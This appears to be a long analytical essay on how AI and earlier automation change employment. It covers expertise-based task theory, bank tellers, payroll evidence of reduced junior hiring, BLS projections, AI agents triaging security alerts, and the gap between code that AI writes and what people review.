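While I is below h, only people with expertise of at least h can work in the occupation. Machines take over its easier tasks, which leaves workers more time for the rest, so they produce more and their pay tends to rise. Once I reaches h, machines do all the expert tasks and anyone can enter, so newcomers arrive and pay falls. In this model, automation always increases total output but always leaves some workers worse off.

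Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They rated a task as more expert if its official description used words that are rare in everyday English and specific to a field. They compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. Relative to the average, occupations that lost easy tasks tended to gain pay and lose workers, while those that lost expert tasks did the reverse. The number of tasks mattered separately, since occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink.

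This measure may undervalue troubleshooting. "Find out why the machine stopped" contains no rare words, but the task can take years to learn. It is also unclear why jobs disappear when automation removes easy tasks, since the hard tasks become no harder and everyone who could do the whole job before still can. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson write that the change "winnows out less expert workers". In a real workplace these would include beginners who had been doing only the easy tasks. Their model has no such beginners, because everyone in an occupation does all its remaining tasks and nobody's expertise grows. Autor and Thompson also accept as plausible the simpler explanation that fewer accounting clerks could now do all the accounting that firms wanted.

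The repair trades only partly fit the theory. The number of machinery maintenance workers, who did the routine tasks, fell by a third, while their pay rose from 86% to 94% of a mechanic's. The theory predicts this when machines take over easy tasks, although employers may also have given some of these workers a new job title. Mechanics gained both jobs and pay relative to computer repairers. When jobs and pay move together, the likelier cause is a change in demand for the work.

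### A worked example

Suppose a factory has 60 technicians who deal with 600 faults a week. Each fault takes four hours: one to log it and restart the machine, two to run standard tests and fit parts, and one to work out the cause. The factory then buys software that takes over one of those hours. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) also start with an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. The pay figures below are invented, but they move in the directions that Autor and Thompson would expect.

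| | Before | Software logs and restarts | Software works out the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician's hours per fault | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Hourly pay | $32 | $36 | $24 |
| Labour cost per fault | $128 | $108 | $72 |
| Technicians needed for 600 faults | 60 | 45 | 45 |

If software takes over the logging, technicians spend a third of their time working out the causes of faults, up from a quarter, and the factory pays more to keep people who are good at diagnosis. The factory pays less if the software works out the causes, because it can then hire anyone who can follow a test procedure and fit a part.

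At first the factory needs only 45 technicians in either case. It would need 800 faults a week to keep all 60 busy. If each repair costs $72 instead of $128, the factory might reach that number by buying more machines or fixing minor faults it used to ignore. It has less reason to do so at $108. Employment is therefore more likely to recover when software takes the expert task, but it will recover only if the factory wants enough extra repairs. Autor and Thompson assume that a 1% fall in the price of an occupation's output raises the amount customers buy by more than 1%.

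The last column is more worrying for oversight, because the factory might end up with 70 technicians, none of whom could find a cause that the software had missed.

### Bank tellers and the limits of demand

Bank tellers are the best-known example of rising demand protecting jobs from automation. The economist James Bessen described the case in "Toil and Technology", a 2015 article in an International Monetary Fund magazine. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) reports that the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

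Cash machines replaced tellers within each branch, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, as Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) explains. In an essay, the writer David Oks reports that the average branch lost over a third of its tellers from 1988 to 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by more than 40%. These changes almost cancelled out, since two-thirds of the tellers in each of 1.4 times as many branches comes to about 93% of the original number. Banks also opened more branches because governments had relaxed the rules on where they could do so.

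Bank teller jobs held up for decades after cash machines arrived, then declined. According to the Richmond Fed (2025), the number of American bank branches peaked at over 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. The Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* puts the number of tellers at about 600,000 in 2010, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 329,480 in May 2025. Oks blames the iPhone. Cash machines did only part of a teller's job, so branches still needed tellers, but a customer with a banking app may not need a branch at all.

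Something similar could happen to software administrators. If AI lets each administrator look after twice as many systems, a bank that doubles its number of systems will keep all its administrators only while each added system still needs some of their time.

Cash machines did not create many repair jobs. In 2002, the United States had 352,000 cash machines and 135,380 workers who repaired computers, office machines and cash machines combined. Even if all of those workers had repaired only cash machines, bank tellers would have outnumbered them almost four to one.

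### Did the new jobs make up for the old ones?

The work of tending machines has grown where employers added machines, or gave them more to do, fast enough to outweigh the drop in attention each one needed. This happened with factory machinery and with office computing as a whole. Whether the growth made up for jobs lost elsewhere depends on which jobs count as tending.

By the bureau's figures, the three machinery trades gained about 200,000 jobs between 2002 and 2025, computer support gained 385,000 and system administration gained 80,000, while computer and office-machine repair lost 70,000, for a net gain of about 600,000. Bookkeeping clerks, data entry keyers, tellers, switchboard operators, file clerks and typists together lost about 1.35 million jobs in those years, more than twice as many. This comparison leaves out factory production workers, whose numbers fell in the valve plants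 that bought new machines. It also doesn't account for other reasons clerical jobs disappeared, such as employers moving work abroad.

Developers also repair software. Counting them and other programmers adds about 710,000 jobs, which almost closes the gap. But developers' jobs usually require a degree, so most of the clerks and typists whose work had disappeared probably couldn't get them.

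## Is AI already removing analyst, support and troubleshooting jobs?

In June 2026, the American occupations most exposed to AI still employed more people than in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. But employers had become much slower to hire people in their early twenties in these occupations. They include customer service and software development, so the slowdown affects people who would have taken complaints about automated systems or written the code that repairs them.

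### Payroll records since 2021

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for firms employing over 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses only firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which prevents a new client's existing staff from being counted as new hiring. The sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Compared with the whole economy, it overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers and underrepresents shops, hotels and restaurants.

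The next step was to rank occupations by AI exposure. The main ranking uses ratings by Eloundou and other researchers, who had the AI model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time that each task takes. Put simply, an occupation's score is:

Exposure = (tasks AI could speed up alone + ½ × tasks it could speed up with added software) ÷ all tasks

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, by the share of tasks that AI could speed up. Tasks that AI could speed up only with added software count as half. If a support worker has ten tasks, and AI could speed up four by itself and two more with added software, the score is (4 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.5.

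This score measures what AI could do. To see what people actually use it for, they used the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic matches conversations with its model Claude to occupational tasks. The index also separates conversations in which people hand Claude a task from those in which they work on it with Claude.

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

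The study's headline figure, a 19% shortfall, combines these two changes. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. If their numbers had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations, there would have been 110, so 89 is a 19% shortfall. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations therefore fell by 11%, not 19%, and about half of the shortfall comes from growth in less exposed occupations. The same calculation gave a 15% shortfall in July 2025, so the gap has widened.

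Exposed occupations employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so their decline reduced this age group's employment by about six percentage points. Growth in other occupations offset most of that loss, so the total fell by only 2%. Employment grew in every older age group. Among workers aged 35 to 49, it rose by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations.

Customer service, where much of the first-tier work happens by phone, shows the same split by age. Employment of older representatives stayed fairly stable or kept growing after 2022, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research. The bank in the earlier example would still have its experienced call takers, but fewer new ones.

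### Fewer hires, with no rise in departures

An occupation can lose young workers because employers dismiss them or because employers stop replacing those who leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured both. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed at every age. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so dismissals cannot explain the employment gap between the two groups. The gap opened because hiring fell further in the exposed occupations. Middle-skill occupations in Europe shrank in much the same way before generative AI, because too few beginners joined.

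One possible exception is California, where Hyman and others found tentative evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI, in a study cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

Pay has hardly changed in response to AI. Base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, although these figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid technical work. Employers may be slow to change salaries, or AI may have opposing effects that cancel out. In Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise, automating an occupation's easy tasks raises its pay and automating its expert tasks lowers it, and AI could be doing some of each.

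How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered overall, automating and collaborative use of Claude together when comparing occupations, and only automating use was clearly associated with lower employment growth among young workers. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automating use had about 10% less employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. The difference was about 4% for those aged 26 to 30 and negligible for those over 40. Collaborative use was associated with about 2% more growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

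One explanation is that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and makes tacit knowledge, such as the bank administrator's hunch about a careless supplier, more valuable. Young workers' employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on written knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on experience. But once the comparison accounts for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, only the result for older workers remains statistically significant.

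A second large study, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025), compares firms instead of occupations. It uses online career profiles and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million US workers at about 285,000 firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to junior employment at other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The junior decline again came mainly from slower hiring.

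This evidence is more direct than the payroll study's because it links the decline to firms that were trying to use AI. However, firms that advertise for AI specialists differ from other firms and might have cut junior hiring anyway.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, give several reasons for caution, and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

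The most obvious objection is that employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT. When the pandemic closed workplaces in 2020, young people in the most exposed occupations, mostly office jobs, did much better than those in the least exposed. Relative to 2018–19, their employment gained about 13 percentage points by the middle of that year, and it has since lost about 30. A sceptic could say the later fall was just the pandemic boom wearing off.

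That accounts for the first 13 points of the decline, but the boom had already worn off by November 2022. The gap then widened by about another 17 points over the next three and a half years, when it should have settled if nothing else had been happening. Something lasting must be holding down young people's employment in these occupations, though it could be a slower change that began before generative AI.

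#### Education

The study's result is weakest when it controls for education. In firms with records back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 18 points relative to the least exposed. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this decline to 9 points. In the larger set of firms with records back to 2021, the same control reduces the decline from 19 points to 6, which is small enough to be due to chance.

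It is hard to know which figure is closer to AI's effect, because more exposed occupations also employ more graduates. In the least exposed group, no occupation has more than 35% graduates. If graduates are struggling for another reason, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer. But if AI replaces what people learn in formal education, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

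Occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees offer a partial check. Employment of young people still fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed, which poor preparation of graduates cannot explain.

#### Interest rates and slow hiring

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. Firms that want to save money can stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people looking for a first job. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) proposed interest rates as an alternative explanation, and also found that exposed and less exposed jobs had begun to diverge before ChatGPT.

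Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this idea with estimates of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. Occupations that react strongly, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if interest rates explained the gap. Allowing for interest rates changed the 18-point gap by only a tenth of a point. However, the estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The timing is better evidence, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

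A general hiring slowdown might have outlasted the high rates. It would also hit exposed occupations hardest, because many of them require a degree. Someone who started work at 18 may have found a job before the slowdown, while a graduate of the same age started looking at 22, in the middle of it. But the gap also appears in occupations that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the sample includes fewer of them. A hiring slowdown is probably only part of the reason young people are doing worse.

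#### Remote work

Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation. Beginners often learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, which is harder from home, so firms that went remote may have found beginners less worth hiring. AI can also help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, so the two causes are easy to confuse. Lambert and Schindler (2026) compared them using online career profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and employment was considerably weaker once they accounted for remote work.

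When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work in the ADP records, using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap in young workers' employment shrank only from 18 points to 15. Among jobs that people generally cannot do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk, young workers' employment also grew more slowly in the occupations more exposed to AI. When the researchers followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires.

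The two teams may disagree because they use different data or because they define beginners differently. Lambert and Schindler define them by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define them by age. Remote work and generative AI may also act together, since firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

#### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

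In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that Danish firms using AI did not reduce junior hiring more than other firms, and that chatbots had no noticeable effect on workers' pay or hours. They combined surveys of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces with official employment records. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI is reducing junior hiring, because the study measured the effects of actual AI use rather than relying on estimates of what AI could do.

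The Danish result conflicts with the American study of 62 million workers, but the two studies define adoption differently. The Danish surveys covered chatbots, which an employee may use to write faster without the employer reorganising any work. The American study counted firms as adopters if they were recruiting people to build AI into their operations, which is more likely to change how many beginners a firm needs. The Danish surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before much of the widening in the ADP data.

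Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing work by Chandar and Klein Teeselink, point out further problems with comparing adopters to other firms. If the bank stops hiring junior analysts because its executives expect to buy AI next year, it counts as a firm that has not adopted AI, although AI is the reason for its decision. Or a growing firm may adopt AI and hire more people at the same time because business is good. These problems could hide an effect of AI in Denmark or exaggerate one in the United States.

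#### Results from other data

SIEPR notes that other researchers have found declines in hiring of young AI-exposed workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, beginning in 2022. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP sample, but by only two points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a difference that could be zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Tucker's analysis of government administrative records by age and industry shows a pattern broadly like ADP's.

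AI has probably reduced junior hiring at some large American employers, because the gap has kept growing and is widest where people use AI to automate tasks. The size of the reduction across the whole economy is much less certain, and 19% probably overstates it.

### Jobs in the occupations that oversee and repair

None of these studies covers oversight workers as a group. The closest substitutes are the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job counts and ten-year projections for the relevant occupations. The table gives recent figures for most of the occupations involved in handling the bank's fault, and for factory mechanics as a contrast.

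The bureau's newest projections, for 2025 to 2035, appear in its guides for *Information Security Analysts* and *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The careers website Assessment.com reproduces the newest figures for help-desk workers in *Computer User Support Specialists*, and the trade publication TechInformed reports those for customer service. The figures for network support, administrators and mechanics are from the previous round of projections. The bureau publishes the network support figures, and those for administrators and mechanics appear in O*NET OnLine's *California Employment Trends* and *Texas Employment Trends*, which also give national totals.

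| Occupation | Jobs | Projected change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | About 2.8 million (2025) | −5% by 2035 |
| Computer user support specialists | 750,600 (2025) | −3.5% by 2035 |
| Computer network support specialists | 152,700 (2024) | +2% by 2034 |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 331,500 (2024) | −4% by 2034 |
| Information security analysts | 192,900 (2025) | +21% by 2035 |
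| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 187,600 (2025) | +6% by 2035 |
| Software developers | 1,717,800 (2025) | +10% by 2035 |
| Industrial machinery mechanics | 439,600 (2024) | +16% by 2034 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of people who answer calls and run servers to shrink a little, while the number who investigate attacks, write software and repair machinery grows. Data scientists, whose work overlaps with that of the bank's data analyst, are in one of the fastest-growing occupations, which the bureau expects to grow 34.6% by 2035. It also expects AI to add work for people who look after computers. Companies that provide computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting should gain about 120,000 jobs, an increase of a quarter.

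The bureau's outlook for support specialists has reversed. In its projections for 2023 to 2033, it expected jobs in both user support and network support to grow. A year later, it expected the two together to lose 3% of their jobs, all of them in user support. The next table compares three rounds of projections. It uses the bureau's figures for all three occupations, along with O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* for testers in the middle round.

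| Occupation | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer user support specialists | +5.1% | −3.7% | −3.5% |
| Information security analysts | +32.7% | +28.5% | +21% |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | +11.8% | +10% | +6% |

Expected growth has therefore also slowed in the two occupations that are still growing. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics first projected a decline in user support, it attributed this to chatbots and other automated troubleshooting tools. It thought these tools might free some specialists for harder cases, but that employers would need fewer specialists overall. It gave different reasons for network support. Small businesses may hire outside firms, and larger ones may prefer network architects, who can also design systems.

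The decline in user support jobs is still only a projection. The starting-year figures in the bureau's last two projections show these jobs increasing by about 3%, from 729,500 in 2024 to 750,600 in 2025. Tester jobs, which the bureau expects to increase, fell by 7%, from 201,700 to 187,600. One-year changes can reflect survey errors, so neither change establishes a trend.

Even a shrinking occupation needs new people. The bureau expects user support to lose about 26,000 jobs over the decade but to have about 39,700 openings every year, as workers retire or move to other occupations. Many beginners could train in those jobs if employers hired them. Employers could instead hire experienced people from elsewhere, or give the work to software and later decide that they do not need a replacement.

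The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow faster for security analysts than for any other occupation in the table, but the field recruits from two occupations that the bureau expects to shrink. Employers often want analysts to have worked in an information technology department first, commonly as a network and systems administrator, according to the bureau. User support can also lead to this work.

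The shrinkage alone would not cause a shortage of security analysts. The bureau projects about 14,100 openings a year for them. User support and system administration together employ over a million people, so if about one in 75 moved into security analysis each year, they would fill every opening. A shortage is more likely if these occupations keep their older staff but hire few young people who want to move up.

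Mechanics face little of this pressure so far. A language model can suggest why a conveyor has stopped, but someone still has to open the housing and replace the bearing. The number of mechanics has increased since 2002, and the projected growth of 16% would continue that trend. The bureau's guide *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights* lists 538,300 jobs across the three occupations in 2024 and projects that the total will grow by 13%.

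### What the projections assume about AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that AI won't advance quickly, so its projections are a poor guide to what would happen if it did. The projections extend past relationships between technology, output and employment ten years ahead. The bureau warns that this method is unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has before.

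The bureau also assumes that nearly everyone who wants a job in 2035 will have one. If AI made workers in every industry 20% more productive, the bureau's model would show 20% more output and the same number of jobs. The employment figures would change only if productivity gains differed between industries, and the bureau says it has no data to estimate such differences. It cautiously adjusts its projections for individual occupations when it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change, as it did for user support.

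It has some reason for caution, since earlier technologies usually changed occupations gradually. But AI is improving very quickly at some of this work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite software engineering tests on which the best AI systems solved 4.4% of problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. If employers come to rely on AI for most programming and testing, the projected growth for developers and testers could easily turn into decline, as happened with user support.

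The bureau's exposure categories are not forecasts either, so they do not fill this gap. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the bureau describes combining five sources. Three estimate what AI could do in each occupation, and two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, are based on what people ask AI to do. The bureau ranked all occupations on each source, took the middle rank within each of the two kinds of source, and grouped occupations with similar results into four categories from "low" to "very high".

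An occupation's category depends on how it compares with other occupations, so "very high" could still mean that AI does only a modest part of the work. The three estimates of what AI could do also assume AI abilities from mid-2023 or earlier. All five sources treat tasks as separate. If AI can do nine of the ten steps in finding a fault, the exposure score will be high, but the bank will still need someone to do the tenth, who may have to understand the other nine.

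Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top category, "very high" exposure, but the bureau projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall by 141,800 while the number of web developers grows by nearly 4%, TechInformed reports. The bureau expects computers to handle more customer service conversations as they get better at speech and language.

### Beginners and mid-level workers

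So far, the measured job losses have been among beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no comparable gap among experienced workers, and employers have more people aged 35 to 49 in occupations exposed to AI than in 2022. If the bank's fraud detector failed tomorrow, the people who know how to find the cause would probably still work there.

Age is only a rough measure of experience, however. A help-desk technician who started at 22 may be mid-level by 28. Among workers aged 26 to 30, those in the most exposed occupations did fall behind. In firms with records since 2021, the gap was about 7 points, compared with 19 for workers aged 22 to 25. In firms with records since 2018, the gap for workers aged 26 to 30 was 5 points, which could be due to chance. Some younger mid-level workers may therefore already be affected, though much less than beginners.

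In occupations with few graduates, the gap also extends to older workers, up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. Much first-tier work does not require a degree, so a support worker with several years' experience may be less secure than a software developer of the same age.

Payroll records from 2026 also could not show a later shortage of mid-level workers, because someone the bank would otherwise have hired in 2023 would have reached six years' experience only in 2029.

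## How does the work change when AI takes the first tier of support and security?

Payroll records show employers hiring fewer beginners, but they don't show what beginners do once hired or which of their tasks AI has taken over. Security teams provide the best evidence on this because they divide their work into explicit tiers, and researchers have tested AI on the lowest one. IT help desks are a useful comparison because they have a similar structure but learn of their mistakes in a different way.

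### What a first-tier analyst does

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Software raises an alert when activity matches a rule. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes how the work is usually divided. Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, sort the alerts and pass on the suspicious ones. Tier 2 analysts investigate those in depth and deal with the damage. Tier 3 analysts, the most experienced, handle major incidents and search for attackers who haven't triggered an alert. A fourth tier manages the centre.

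Most alerts are harmless, and a large centre may receive tens of thousands a day. *CORTEX* (2025) cites false-alarm rates near 99% from research and 40–45% from industry reports. Some false alarms occur even when a rule works perfectly. It may flag an administrator testing a bank's defences at night, for example, and only someone who knows the bank can tell that the activity is innocent.

Suppose a rule triggers an alert because the bank's web server has rejected forty requests from one address within a minute. The analyst looks up the requests. If they were all for the same misspelled page, the cause is probably a broken link, and the analyst closes the alert. If they were for "admin", then "backup", then "old", somebody is probably running a program that guesses the names of hidden folders. The analyst then checks whether any guess succeeded and what other activity came from that address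 during the night, and passes the case to Tier 2.

After a few hundred such alerts, an analyst knows what an ordinary night looks like on that network. This is tacit knowledge, like what the bank's administrator knew about the careless supplier. *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), a report from SANS, a company that trains and certifies security staff, describes this repetitive work as the way juniors acquire pattern recognition and technical judgment.

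First-tier work on a help desk means resetting passwords and solving familiar problems. Gerhard Kessel, a security practitioner with over 20 years' experience, points out that security careers traditionally started on the help desk. If AI takes over the first tier in both support and security, it removes entry-level work from two stages of the same career.

Help desks and SOCs differ most in how they discover mistakes. A help desk learns of many errors because callers whose problems persist call again, but a SOC has to search for intrusions whose alerts an analyst wrongly closed. Help desks can still miss a single fault behind many separate calls. In the bank's fraud fault, a chatbot could release each blocked payment and leave every caller satisfied. Unless someone had set it to look for patterns across calls, the bank would learn of the fault later than it did with people on the phones.

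### Which steps AI agents now take

In Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), engineer Omar Santos lists the tasks that agents now generally do well: sorting alerts, pulling records from log-search tools, checking them against reports of known threats, and connecting related events. *CORTEX* divides these steps among separate agents. One chooses how to investigate, others fetch the evidence, and another weighs it and decides. Together, they do everything the analyst did in the web-server example.

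How well AI agents judge security alerts depends heavily on their design. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The agents saw one alert at a time and had to choose what else to look up. Five common designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. Often an agent ran a search, found nothing, and concluded that nothing had happened, although it might have searched in the wrong place. When searches came back empty, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Having an agent review its own decision made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

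Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second argues against it, and a third acts as judge and requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it on. With the same underlying model, this system missed only seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. A much smaller model did almost as well in the same arrangement, so a centre might not need an expensive one.

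By these figures, people would receive about 230 alerts, nearly all of them real attacks, and the system would close the other 1,017 or so by itself, seven of them by mistake. A person checking closed alerts at random would have to read about 145, on average, to find one mistake.

This test was easier than real work in some ways. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and attacks made up 18% of the sample, far more than in a real centre. The system wrongly passed on about 1.2% of the harmless alerts. In a centre that receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from real attacks, the same error rate would send people about 120 false alarms along with the ten attacks. Analysts would still have to sort those, but a few could do it.

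Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued language models for routine jobs such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They had long worried about false alarms, but as they delegated more to AI, they worried about attacks that nobody would notice. AI improved a great deal during those 16 months, so the earlier interviews may be out of date.

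An earlier field study, summarised in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), found that analysts used AI mostly as an assistant. Over ten months, 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, of which 31% were about understanding commands and 22% were about writing or editing text. Analysts who ask AI what a suspicious command does may learn faster than those who have to look it up, but they learn nothing from a command they never see because an AI agent has closed the alert.

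### What security staff and job advertisements report

ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 of them in May 2026, all of whom used AI at work. Of these, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year, including 18% who said it had done so significantly, while only 12% said the need had grown. But 53% agreed that AI was creating new types of entry-level role, so at least 9% must have given both answers. The two are compatible, since an employer could cut ten alert-sorting jobs and create two that involve supervising agents.

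Survey respondents also reported how AI had changed the way people spend their time. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), a set of slides from a US government webinar, gives the full answers.

| Activity | More time | No change | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to trust or act on AI's recommendations | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Reviewing or validating AI's output | 63% | 13% | 24% |
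| Overseeing security systems or procedures | 39% | 31% | 30% |
| Hands-on security tasks | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| Tasks without AI's help | 28% | 24% | 48% |

Checking has clearly grown, but it is unclear whether hands-on work has shrunk. Respondents were just as divided about learning, with 37% saying AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36% saying it had not. More worryingly, 24% were often or very often expected to act on AI's output without fully understanding how it was produced, so they can do little to correct the AI they nominally supervise.

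SANS surveyed 947 security leaders and recruiters, more than half of them in North America. Its announcement, *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), ranks the roles that AI has reduced. SOC and security analysts come first (32%), ahead of threat intelligence analysts (26%) and incident responders (22%). These figures are weak evidence of job losses, because the title of the chart behind them describes roles where AI is changing the mix of tasks, which might not involve losing any jobs. SANS's executives also said that "reductions" could mean hiring freezes or merged roles as well as layoffs, according to SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026). When SANS asked about AI's main effects on teams, only 16% chose a smaller headcount, while 49% chose less time spent on manual analysis.

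A better clue about beginners is that only 4% of respondents in the same survey found entry-level posts the hardest to fill, while 72% named mid-level, senior or expert ones. Employers evidently have plenty of beginners to choose from and too few people with experience. Training too few beginners could be causing that shortage, but experienced people were scarce before AI too, and SANS itself calls the damage to the training pipeline an emerging hypothesis.

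The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of technology and recruitment companies founded by Cisco, studied cybersecurity job advertisements in the G7 countries from October 2025 to March 2026. There were 9.5% more than a year earlier. Cisco reports that the number with a senior title grew by 65%, and the number with a junior title by 5.9%. Employers asked for AI skills in 28.5% of the advertisements, up from 14.2%. The new skills they sought in security operations centre (SOC) analysts included supervising AI agents, checking their output and handling the exceptions the agents couldn't resolve.

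The sharp contrast between senior and junior jobs is based on a small share of advertisements. Senior titles appeared in 6.7% of them and junior titles in 0.7%. The other 92.6% had neither, so a beginner's job advertised simply as "SOC analyst" would not count as junior. The number of advertisements may also differ from the number of hires, because employers may advertise one post several times or fill a post without advertising it.

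The organisations behind these figures also have something to sell. ISC2 and SANS sell certifications, and SANS's main conclusion is that security teams lack skills more than staff, which makes training the obvious remedy. The Consortium's members include Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (2026), and these companies sell AI tools. Training companies gain if employers worry about their future experts, and companies that sell agents gain if employers believe that analysts will move up to supervising those agents. These interests may affect which questions the organisations ask and which answers they put in the headline, but they don't make the figures false.

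Industry statistics can also be unreliable even when they are unbiased. *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs* (Ross, 2025) lists four estimates of the world's unfilled security jobs, ranging from 2.8 million to 4.8 million. Opinion surveys have a further weakness because they reach people who have jobs. ISC2's sample leaves out someone who never got a first post in a SOC, and a manager may not know whether the team would have hired that person without AI.

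### Does AI create more checking than it removes?

The time people spend checking AI's work depends on how much it produces, what share of it they check and how long each check takes. The best measurements come from software development, because companies record who reviewed each change to their code. In many companies, developers ask a colleague to read their changes before they go into use. For the bank, this review would be one of the last chances to catch a bad repair to its fraud detector.

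*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled and the number of developers also grew, so the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

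The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People still reviewed and commented on more changes than before, because there were 310 changes by April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. The table applies the percentages to these totals.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
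|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed the change | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI created more checking work than the company's staff could do, and the company left part of it to AI. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment, which probably took less time and thought than written reviews.

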